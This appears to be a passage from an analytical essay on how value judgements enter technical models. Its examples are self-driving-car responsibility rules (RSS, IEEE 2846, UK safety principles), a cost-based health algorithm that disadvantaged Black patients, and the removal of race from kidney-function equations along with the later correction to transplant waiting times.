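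In another example, a pedestrian is running at 10 kilometres an hour on a residential road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a car should not enter her path within about 15 metres of her, but that she is responsible if it enters farther away and she runs into it. The parameters they state give a stopping distance of about 5 metres, not 15. Whichever distance a regulator adopted, the runner would be responsible for colliding with a car that entered her path farther away than that.

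People hidden from view are the hardest case, because a car that allowed for a fast-moving vehicle or person behind every obstacle could hardly move. RSS therefore lets the car assume a limit on how fast hidden road users are moving. If a child is behind a parked car, it can assume that "the occluded pedestrian will not perform a cut-in". If it instead had to be able to stop for a child who might appear 15 metres ahead, with a response time of 1 second and assured braking of 4 m/s², it could travel at only about 5 metres per second. Driving down a 300-metre street lined with parked cars would then take 60 seconds, instead of 22 at 30 miles an hour. The assumption saves the passengers 38 seconds and leaves the child with the risk. It also treats the child's behaviour as the unreasonable part of the accident, although a four-year-old chasing a ball cannot be expected to know the rules.

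Some collisions have no clearly responsible party. For example, a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind it hits that vehicle. The driver behind was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance, and the car that swerved was not in the collision. To guard against this at 30 metres per second, a following car that could brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay 45 metres back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that drivers commonly keep a much shorter distance. Common practice is reasonable evidence of what drivers will tolerate, but the people in the stationary vehicle did not choose the risk.

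### What regulators can change

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. They want regulators to set the parameters, because these determine what drivers may assume about other people, and they want discussion of the parameters to start early. Regulators could choose the assured braking, the response times and the braking expected from the car in front. They could even protect the hidden child, since the maximum speeds assumed for hidden road users are also parameters and can vary from place to place. To make cars slow down beside parked cars near a school, a regulator could raise the maximum speed assumed for hidden pedestrians there, without changing the structure of RSS.

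*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls RSS's boundary between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts. That is a reason to give the public a say in RSS's parameters, which is possible because they are stated openly.

A regulator can set different parameters for two kinds of road user only if the model distinguishes them. It cannot require more caution around children than around adults if the model classes both as "pedestrians". It could set stricter values for all pedestrians, but this would also slow cars where only adults are walking. Adding a category for children means changing the model, and it helps only if the car's sensors can tell a child from an adult reliably enough.

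The fifth rule has a deeper limitation, because RSS does not distinguish accidents by severity. Suppose a child runs out too late for a car to stop, and the car can avoid her only by swerving and scraping an empty parked car. The rule requires the car to avoid an accident only if it can do so without causing another, so it does not require the swerve. If the car swerves anyway, it is responsible for the scrape. No value of b, B or the response time changes this, because the rule counts the scrape and the child's death alike as accidents. The harm formula likewise failed to distinguish a death from a broken leg.

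Hardly anyone would spare the parked car rather than the child, so a more detailed scale of severity would improve the model. People would disagree more about a swerve that might slightly injure a cyclist but would probably save a pedestrian's life. The model would predict the cars' movements equally well with or without the more detailed scale, whether to swerve is morally contested, and the parameters cannot express the trade-off. The structure of RSS therefore fails the three-question test here, although its parameters mostly pass.

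Engineers have a reason to structure RSS this way, which is that a car can work out its duty to each other road user separately and then obey the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that adding a single duty could make this method fail. If cars also had to accelerate when someone approached fast from behind, a car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Resolving such conflicts means considering all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation and a different kind of proof. Weighing a scrape against a death would probably create the same difficulty. Engineers may well decide, perhaps rightly, that a simple model with a proof will save more lives than a complex one without, but the choice still affects whom the model protects.

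Other models also leave out behaviour for which someone else would be to blame. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a method by Althoff and colleagues that calculates where other road users could go, but excludes movements that would make them solely responsible for an accident. The paper endorses the general approach because a car cannot avoid every collision that others might cause. This is true, but deciding whether someone is "solely responsible" is a legal or moral judgement, and it determines which movements the car prepares for.

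### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

The engineering association IEEE has tried to standardise these assumptions. Its standard IEEE 2846-2022 sets out a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a list of driving scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains that the assumptions concern how road users move, and lists pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users, and vehicles driven by a person or a machine. The standard is meant to help an automated vehicle drive safely "without unnecessarily constraining its behavior on the road".

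"Foreseeable" is a better test than "lawful" for someone in Herzberg's position. Uber's operators met jaywalkers routinely, so a company could hardly call them unforeseeable. The word "reasonably" is harder to define. Suppose researchers find that one emergency stop in 1,000 involves braking harder than 8 m/s². Whether that is frequent enough to require a longer gap cannot be determined from the data alone. It also depends on how much delay people will accept to prevent a rear-end collision, and possibly on who would be injured in it.

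IEEE covers the choice of values for the assumptions in a separate document, IEEE 3321-2024. IEEE (2024) describes it as guidance on finding values for a given situation, updating them as the situation changes, and checking the choice against the safety model's output. An engineer can follow this guidance and still need somebody to say how safe the result should be. The working group's web page warns that complying with the guidance does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

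The list of road users has changed as well. The IEEE working group's February 2024 status report describes a draft amendment that would add scenarios and types of road user to the 2022 standard, and IEEE now lists the amendment as approved (2846a-2025). A standards body can therefore change a model's categories as well as its parameters. This change took about three years, though, and a cyclist or wheelchair user who wants a new category would first have to know that the committee exists.

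### Britain's safety principles

Britain is approaching the same problem through a general standard of driving. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The government collected evidence on the statement between June and September 2025. On 17 June 2026, the minister Simon Lightwood announced to Parliament a consultation on draft principles, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

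The law firm CMS reports in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government has drafted ten principles and that the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026. The core aim is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The list ends with cyber resilience and explainability, according to an article with the same title by another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026).

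The government will use the principles to decide which vehicles to authorise, according to its consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The principles will also guide a yearly evaluation of how the vehicles perform, and ministers expect the full system of regulation to be in place by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a minister's letter in *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

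A standard based on careful and competent driving has a clear advantage over a list of approved variables because a regulator can apply it without deciding which labels a car's software should use. A careful driver slows down for a person pushing a bicycle across the road, whether she thinks of that person as a pedestrian or a cyclist. Uber's car in Tempe would have failed to meet this standard.

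The standard is less helpful when careful drivers disagree. Some slow down beside parked cars in case a child runs out, while others keep to the speed limit. The Department for Transport commissioned deliberative research into what the public understands by careful and competent driving, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) notes that the government published it alongside the consultation. The government opened the consultation to everyone and told people they did not need technical expertise. People without knowledge of modelling could therefore say how a car should behave near parked cars and leave engineers to work out which variables that requires.

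The government's measure of safety will also affect which harms are visible. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers would kill 100 people over a certain distance, 70 inside vehicles and 30 outside them. An automated fleet covering the same distance kills 80, 40 inside and 40 outside. The fleet is safer overall, but it kills a third more pedestrians and cyclists. A yearly evaluation would show this only if it counted the two groups separately, just as a power grid model must record cuts by district to show that one district bears most of them.

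## Health-care spending as a measure of medical need

A hospital that wants to give extra help to the patients who need it most has no direct measure of need in its records. It has to use a *proxy*, a measurable variable that stands in for the one that matters. Many American hospitals and insurers have used software that treats a patient's future medical costs as the proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines how that choice affected Black patients.

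### Equal scores, unequal health

Health systems used the software's patient risk scores to select patients for high-risk care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for enrolment, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment. By industry estimates, companies apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

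Outsiders can rarely study such software in detail, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores and its objective, along with the medical and insurance records of the patients it had scored. Their main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. They compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well in both groups, then

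E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

where R is the score, H is the patient's actual health in the following year, and E is the average. Their main measure of H was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26 per cent more than the 3.8 among White patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests showed the same pattern, and Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

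To see how the gap affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without it. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients selected automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. These figures show how large the gap was, but they don't predict what better software would achieve, because the simulation used illnesses from the year after the score, which no algorithm could have known when scoring patients.

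### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The software was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, its *target variable*. It used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs, but did not use race. Its forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, later spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

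The problem was that illness and spending were related differently for Black and White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients. Average spending on Black patients was higher, but only because they were considerably sicker. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely reasons: poorer patients may lack transport or time off work, Black patients have less trust in the health system, and some doctors treat them differently.

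A better forecast of spending would not have removed the disparity. Suppose a Black woman and a White woman each have four chronic conditions, and their care next year will cost $12,199 and $14,000 respectively. If patients need a predicted cost of at least $13,000 to enter the programme, then even with a perfect forecast the White woman gets a place and the equally ill Black woman does not.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, a 2023 reanalysis, trained simple and complex models to predict future health-care costs, then tested how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases. It concludes that if cost is the only target available, leaving out some predictors can make a tool both fairer and more accurate at predicting medical need.

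The fault also involves causal structure. Spending depends on access to health care as well as illness, so a modeller who treats it as a measure of illness alone will mistake poor access for good health. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, advise modellers who cannot observe access to work out how ethnicity affects it and how it might affect costs.

### Three targets, three groups of patients

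Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The algorithms differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
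|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did best on its own target, but all three did reasonably well on the others. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions algorithm accounted for 18.2 per cent of avoidable costs, almost as much as the 18.7 per cent for those selected by the total-cost algorithm. The share of selected patients who were Black varied far more. Out of every 1,000 places, the total-cost algorithm would give 141 to Black patients and the chronic-conditions algorithm would give them 267. If the number of places stayed fixed, switching from the total-cost algorithm to the chronic-conditions one would mean that at least 126 White patients per 1,000 places lost theirs.

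Doctors did little to correct the original score, although they could look at patients' records. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2 per cent. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so doctors were not solely responsible for this result.

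### The case for a technical correction

An engineer can say that the software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, that cost was a poor measure of them, and that changing the measure solved the problem. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and others, calls this kind of error "label choice bias" ("label" means the target variable). In their experience, it is far more common than choosing the right target but predicting it poorly for some groups. They advise examining the target first, before inputs such as race.

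The software's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on nearly 3.7 million patients, in which Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested keeping the same data and training process but replacing cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This change reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

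The engineer's even better argument is that total cost was a poor target whatever the programme was for. Care management mostly works by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. It cannot prevent much of the spending on, say, planned surgery. Someone choosing patients to save money should therefore look for high avoidable costs, while someone trying to help the sickest should look at illness.

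But the accountant and the doctor would then choose different replacements. In the experiment, the accountant's target selected a group that was 21.0 per cent Black, and the doctor's target selected a group that was 26.7 per cent Black. More data on the same patients would not show which of them was right, because they want the programme to do different things.

The original goal was also less clear than the engineer suggests. The software was UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The company responded that the study had validated its cost model as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". New York's regulators told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. The company's defence works only if cost was the proper goal, but some buyers may have had that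 goal. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a proxy for need from those who want to find expensive patients in order to reduce spending. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme existed partly to cut costs. Calling the target a mistake therefore means judging that health should have come first, a judgement most patients would probably share.

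### What counts as need

Even if everyone agrees that extra care should go to those who need it most, developers still have to define need. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) suggests that they used cost partly because need is hard to define.

The number of chronic conditions is a better measure, but it also has faults. It ignores severity, so a patient with high blood pressure, an underactive thyroid and obesity scores higher than a patient who has only cancer. Doctors also diagnose fewer illnesses in people they rarely see. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes underestimates the risk for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A count of diagnoses may therefore have the same fault as the cost measure, in a milder form. Researchers can correct that with better testing, which doesn't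 conflict with anyone's values.

Measures of need would still differ in other ways even with perfect records. In this invented example, three patients are candidates for one place in the programme, which would help each of them in a different way.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of an emergency admission without the programme | 80% | 40% | 10% |
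| Chance of an emergency admission with the programme | 75% | 20% | 8% |
| Days of severe pain that the programme would prevent | 5 | 10 | 90 |

Ann is the most ill and the most likely to go to hospital. But the programme would lower her risk of admission by only 5 percentage points, compared with 20 for Ben. If need means how much the programme would reduce a patient's risk of admission, Ben should get the place. If need means avoidable suffering, Cara should get it. A hospital manager, a doctor and a patients' group could accept every number in the table and still each choose a different person.

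Estimating capacity to benefit also requires a different causal structure. An ordinary risk score forecasts how ill or expensive a patient will be. To estimate benefit, a modeller has to compare what would happen to the same patient with and without the programme, which means adding a variable for enrolment and an arrow from it to health. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems avoid this harder problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. That assumption would favour Ann, even though the programme would prevent fewer admissions for her than for Ben and relieve less pain for her than for Cara.

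Using total cost as a measure of illness doesn't fail the three-question test for neutrality, because the evidence counts against it at the first question. But forecasts of illness, benefit and suffering can all be true at once, so the evidence does not favour one over another, and the choice among them changes who gets care. Whether a hospital can undo that choice depends on what the software reports. If it reports only a count of conditions, the hospital can lower the threshold and admit more people, but Cara will always come after Ann. If it reports separate forecasts of illness, avoidable admissions and pain, the hospital can decide how to weigh them and change its mind later.

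Separate forecasts of illness, pain and benefit would therefore be more neutral, but some are harder to produce than others. The software already read diagnoses from insurance claims, so its makers could have predicted illness without collecting new data. Claims are a poor guide to how much pain a patient is in, and a reliable estimate of benefit would probably need a trial in which some patients joined the programme and others did not. A developer in a hurry will tend to define need by what is already in the claims.

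### Later research and software in use

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar bias in models trained on a nationally representative American survey, and reduced it with simple corrections. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a tool that makes bad targets easier to detect, on the choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as the target. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, was enough for the tool to identify the least biased of the three.

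*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two models that differed only in whether they learned to predict cost or the number of chronic conditions. Predicting conditions substantially reduced the racial gap. The difference between the two models was 0.47 of a condition, in a population that averaged 1.35 conditions per patient. This is good evidence against using cost, but weaker evidence that a count of conditions is the right replacement, because the comparison used that count to measure the gap. The 84 per cent reduction in the manufacturer's data has the same limitation. Neither result would reflect the needs of a patient like Cara, who has few conditions and a great deal of pain.

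There is less evidence about whether the products in use have changed. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues were working unpaid with the manufacturer and hoped to include a better target in a future version. Since November 2019, an initiative at the University of Chicago has helped health systems check their algorithms. Emily Bembeneck, who directs the university's Center for Applied AI, says in Chicago Booth's *Holding algorithmic bias at bay* that "people came to us". Her remark suggests interest from the industry, but it doesn't show how many hospitals now use a different target or who chose it. An expert panel's *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* recommend involving patients and communities at every stage of an algorithm's life and identifying trade-offs explicitly. For a care-management programme, that would mean asking patients what should count as need before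 the developers choose a target.

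## Race as a variable in kidney function estimates

The software that ranked patients by future spending put Black patients at a disadvantage even though it did not use race. By 2020, many doctors believed that the standard American formulas for kidney function also put Black patients at a disadvantage, in this case by using race. Removing race made the formulas less accurate by some measures, so the people deciding whether to remove it had to consider what they wanted besides accuracy.

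### From a blood test to a transplant

Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres per 1.73 square metres of body surface. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, the best way to measure GFR is to put a chemical such as iothalamate into the blood and measure how fast the kidneys clear it into the urine. That is too cumbersome for routine use, so laboratories calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less.

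American laboratories relied on two equations, known as MDRD (1999) and CKD-EPI (2009). The 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

C is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. For a man of 50 with a creatinine level of 3.68, the equation gives 18.0 if he is not Black and 20.9 if he is. MDRD used a larger race multiplier, 1.212.

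An eGFR below 60 is enough for a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, and lower values mark more severe stages and affect which drugs a doctor will prescribe. In the United States, an adult on the transplant list starts to gain waiting time once their GFR is 20 or less, or from the day they began regular dialysis if that is earlier (Howell, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, 2023). The wait averages three to five years, according to the Associated Press's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

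Two men of 50 with the same blood test could therefore register on the same day, and only the one who was not Black would start to gain waiting time. Unless the Black man went on dialysis, he would gain none until his estimate without the multiplier fell to 17.3. If that estimate fell by 2 units a year (an invented rate), this would take about four months, or about 16 months if it had been exactly 20 when he registered.

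### Why the equations included race

The modellers used regression to find the formula that best predicted measured GFR from creatinine and a few facts about the patient. In their samples, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured GFR. A formula without race therefore underestimated Black participants' kidney function on average, and the modellers added a multiplier to correct that average.

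Later data confirmed the difference. In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 1,248 Americans with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black. At the same age, sex and measured GFR, Black participants had 10.7 per cent more creatinine than the other participants.

Nobody has fully explained this. Doctors had often treated race as a stand-in for muscle mass, because muscle produces creatinine. Hsu and colleagues added height, lean body mass, an electrical measure of body composition and the amount of creatinine in the urine to their model. The multiplier for Black participants fell only from 12.8 to 8.7 per cent, so these measurements accounted for about a third of it. The percentage of a person's African genetic ancestry worked as well as race, but ancestry too may stand in for social or economic causes.

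### Objections to the variable

Race is a social category that is not defined by how people's bodies handle creatinine. The equations allow two values, Black and not Black, for a population that includes recent immigrants from Ethiopia and people with one Black grandparent. The original data were also limited. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the MDRD sample of 1,628 patients included 187 Black people, and that study staff assigned race without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour.

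The multiplier also varied between samples. It was 21.2 per cent in MDRD, 15.9 per cent in the 2009 equation and 12.8 per cent in the data of Hsu and colleagues. An estimate of 17 becomes 19.7 with the 2009 multiplier and 20.6 with MDRD's, so the choice of multiplier could determine whether a patient began to gain waiting time.

Better data could resolve these complaints about evidence, but the moral objection would remain. Even a multiplier that is right on average is wrong for many individuals, and when it is too high for a Black patient, it delays diagnosis and a transplant. Black Americans are already more than three times as likely as White Americans to suffer kidney failure. In MDedge's *Dropping race-based eGFR adjustment gains traction*, the kidney specialist Nwamaka Eneanya says that nobody designed the adjustment to oppress patients, but that nobody thought about its repercussions.

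### How each equation divides the error

Some hospitals responded by dropping the multiplier and leaving the rest of the equation alone. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared this shortcut with an equation they refitted without race. They also tested cystatin C, a blood protein that the kidneys filter as they do creatinine. The table gives each equation's median error for Black and non-Black people in a separate sample of 4,050, 579 of them Black, and the share of each group it placed in the right stage of kidney function. The gap is the difference between the two groups' errors, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

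| Equation | Error for Black participants | Error for others | Gap | Right stage, Black participants | Right stage, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 | 63% | 69% |
| The same, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Creatinine refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 | 62% | 67% |
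| Cystatin C alone, no race (2012) | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 | 63% | 66% |
| Both markers, refitted without race (2021) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 | 68% | 70% |

Among the equations whose only blood marker is creatinine, the one that includes race has the smallest gap in error between Black patients and everyone else. Dropping the race multiplier puts nearly all the error on Black patients. Refitting the equation without race leaves the gap as wide as dropping the multiplier does, but splits the error almost evenly, with estimates too low for Black patients and too high for everyone else.

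Inker and colleagues also varied the share of Black participants in the data used for fitting, from none to all. This changed the size of the error for Black and non-Black participants, but not the gap between the two groups' errors. So whoever chooses the sample for a creatinine equation without race also decides how to divide a fixed amount of error between the two groups.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to that decision. When the results are weighted by the make-up of the test sample, the equation with race puts about 68.1 per cent of people in the right stage, the shortcut 67.6 per cent and the refitted equation 66.3 per cent. Black patients are only one in seven of the sample, so the shortcut scores higher than the refitted equation even though it is the worst of the three for them.

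The result also depends on how close an estimate has to be to count as accurate. In the data of Hsu and colleagues, 86 per cent of Black participants' estimates fell within 30 per cent of the measured value whether or not the creatinine equation included race. But 42 per cent fell within 10 per cent of the measured value with race in the equation, compared with 31 per cent without it. Someone who accepts a 30 per cent margin will see no loss in leaving race out, but the loss may seem large to a doctor choosing a drug for a patient whose kidney function is near a cut-off.

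Whether it is worse to estimate kidney function too low or too high can depend on the treatment being considered. Inker and colleagues explain that an estimate that is too low can bring earlier treatment, but it can also lead to a false diagnosis or rule out a useful drug. An estimate that is too high can hide kidney disease and expose a patient to treatments that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. A low estimate helps a Black patient who hopes for a transplant, but it may hurt the same patient when a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe the diabetes drug metformin.

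### The task force's decision

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on the question. It identified 26 ways of estimating GFR and narrowed them to five, according to the American Society of Nephrology (2021). *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the six attributes on which it judged each approach:

- whether laboratories had a standardised test
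- how easily they could adopt the equation
- how diverse the population behind the equation was
- how well it matched measured GFR
- what it would do to care, research and national statistics
- how far it centred on patients

Accuracy was one of the six. The National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities* says the task force included two African American patients and held public comment periods before reaching a unanimous decision. In September 2021 the task force recommended that all American laboratories adopt the refitted creatinine equation at once, because it does not use race, its development included a diverse sample, its possible harms do not fall disproportionately on any one group, and every laboratory could start using it immediately. Cynthia Delgado, one of the chairs, said the approach "balanced social justice with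 scientific rigor". Inker, Eneanya and two of their coauthors on the paper that introduced the equation also sat on the task force.

The third reason is a moral judgement about the table. The new equation's errors, 3.6 in one direction for Black patients and 3.9 in the other for everyone else, are even-handed if fairness means errors of equal size, but less fair than the old equation's if it means that two people with the same kidney function should get the same estimate.

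According to *CYSTATIN C*, the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation, without the value for Black patients, because Black people are a smaller share of Europe's population. In American data, this shortcut, shown in the table, is accurate for the majority but underestimates Black patients' kidney function by 7.1. The error may be smaller in Europe, since it is unclear whether the American adjustment suits Black people elsewhere. Still, two expert bodies in the same field chose different equations, partly because they serve different populations.

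The three-question test for neutrality works poorly here. With creatinine alone, the evidence leans towards including race, so the rival models do not fit the evidence quite equally well. An institution that dislikes the variable can also remove the adjustment by dividing out the multiplier, if it accepts the larger error. By these criteria, including race looks like an ordinary engineering choice. But the test is designed to detect when a model leaves out distinctions that people need and cannot recover. In the earlier cases, a richer vocabulary was usually more neutral because each side could use the variables it cared about and ignore the rest. Opponents of the race term objected to drawing the distinction at all, so adding variables cannot satisfy them.

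People complained about the race variable, a panel that included patients considered it in public, and the modellers supplied a replacement. An engineer can fairly reply that the system worked. But the panel was deliberating about which variables a model should use, and the workflow in Dalrymple's thesis leaves that to experts.

### Critics of removal

Before the decision, Andrew Levey, who had led work on the 2009 equation, argued with colleagues for "a more cautious approach". Under this approach, doctors would tell patients that the estimate used race, accommodate those who did not want to identify their race, and use cystatin C where it helped. Levey later became a co-author of the 2021 equations. Hsu and colleagues concluded that their data did not support removing race from creatinine equations, because this would add systematic error, especially for Black patients.

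In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) argues that the old equations led to the same treatment advice for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR, as a fair test should. He also cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis of chronic kidney disease under the new equation. Some of them may never have had the disease, but the overestimate of 3.9 suggests that doctors will now miss it in others.

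The evidence on his first point is mixed. The 2009 equation was unbiased for both groups in the data used to fit it. In the new sample it overestimated Black participants' GFR by 3.7, but that error disappeared after Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR. The gap between the groups remained, because the equation then underestimated everyone else's GFR. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, so the sample provides very little evidence about errors near 20, where waiting time begins.

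This weakens the claim that the old equation overestimated Black transplant candidates' kidney function, but not the complaint that two people with identical blood tests joined the waiting list at different times because the equation included race, a category that nobody could link to a cause.

### Correcting the waiting list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American waiting list, banned formulas with a race variable from 27 July 2022. Its board then voted unanimously to adjust the waiting times of Black candidates already on the list, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. From 5 January 2023, every transplant programme had a year to search these candidates' old medical records, recalculate their kidney function estimates without race and apply for any waiting time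 they would have gained.

The network had to use the racial category again to undo its effects. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, explains that only candidates registered as Black or African American qualify, including those also registered with other races, because the multiplier was not applied to anyone else. Programmes could not have identified the people to compensate if they had not recorded race.

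Programmes completed 6,103 corrections in the first six months, according to Howell. The median award was 1.7 years of waiting time and the largest was 16.4. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that by June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a total of 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 years each. Of them, 7,484 had received a kidney.

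Both news reports describe a study led by Rohan Khazanchi that compared transplant rates before and after January 2023. The rate for Black candidates rose immediately by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then levelled off. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly, and White patients still had the highest rate. In a commentary on the study, L. Ebony Boulware wrote that the findings suggest the policy did not harm people of other races.

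That seems right for the groups as a whole. For any single kidney, though, moving one person up the queue moves someone else down, and such losses would be harder to see because transplants were increasing over the same period. We can't tell from transplant rates whether the people who moved down have a complaint, because that depends on whether they had a claim to a place they held partly because of the multiplier.

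Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Associated Press gives two possible reasons: some people learn they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, so they have no earlier test to recalculate, and some transplant centres may have lacked the staff to trace old results from other hospitals. The policy covered only people on the waiting list, so it did not help anyone who had died or whose doctor had never referred them. A study summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* finds that changing the equation is probably not enough to achieve equity, because many other inequalities remain.

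### Cystatin C as a way out

The dispute exists because creatinine levels differ between groups for reasons that nobody can measure. For cystatin C, by contrast, Hsu and colleagues found a difference of 0.03 per cent between Black and other participants with the same age, sex and measured GFR, which is indistinguishable from zero. An equation based on cystatin C without race had median errors of about 0.3 in both groups. Its estimates were within 10 per cent of measured GFR for 41 per cent of Black participants, compared with 42 per cent for the equation that used creatinine and race.

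This case strongly supports the engineering view. Two camps argued over whether to include race, and a better measurement made including it unnecessary. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, notes that both research teams concluded that cystatin C is promising.

The conflict shrinks but does not disappear. In Inker and colleagues' larger sample, cystatin C alone nearly closed the gap in error between the groups, but it placed only 63 per cent of Black participants and 66 per cent of others in the right stage. Using creatinine and cystatin C together raised those figures to 68 and 70 per cent but left a gap of 3.0, about as wide as that of the old creatinine equation with race. Adding race to the two markers would narrow the gap to 1.9. A doctor who cares most about the accuracy of each patient's estimate will use both markers,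 while one who cares most about equal errors between groups may prefer cystatin C alone. The evidence is weaker for the very ill, because Inker and colleagues studied adults outside hospital without other serious conditions.

A cystatin C test costs more than a creatinine test, and few laboratories ran it routinely in 2021. The task force recommended a national effort to make it widely available, especially for confirming a first estimate. Until that happens, patients whose clinics can't order the test will get estimates from the creatinine equation, with its errors.

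Use of the 2021 creatinine equation is spreading. In June 2026, American pharmacy organisations and the National Kidney Foundation (2026) urged its use for decisions about medicines as well, in place of an older formula that also contains no race term. An underestimate of kidney function can lead to too small a dose, and an overestimate to too large a dose, so an error that helps a patient on the transplant list may harm the same patient when a medicine is prescribed.

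## Regional weights and national boundaries in climate-economy models

The choice of kidney equation determined how error was divided between two groups of patients. Economists who model climate change face a similar choice on a much larger scale. Cutting emissions costs some people money now and protects others from damage, mostly elsewhere and later. To work out how far to cut, economists have to add up the gains and losses of both groups.

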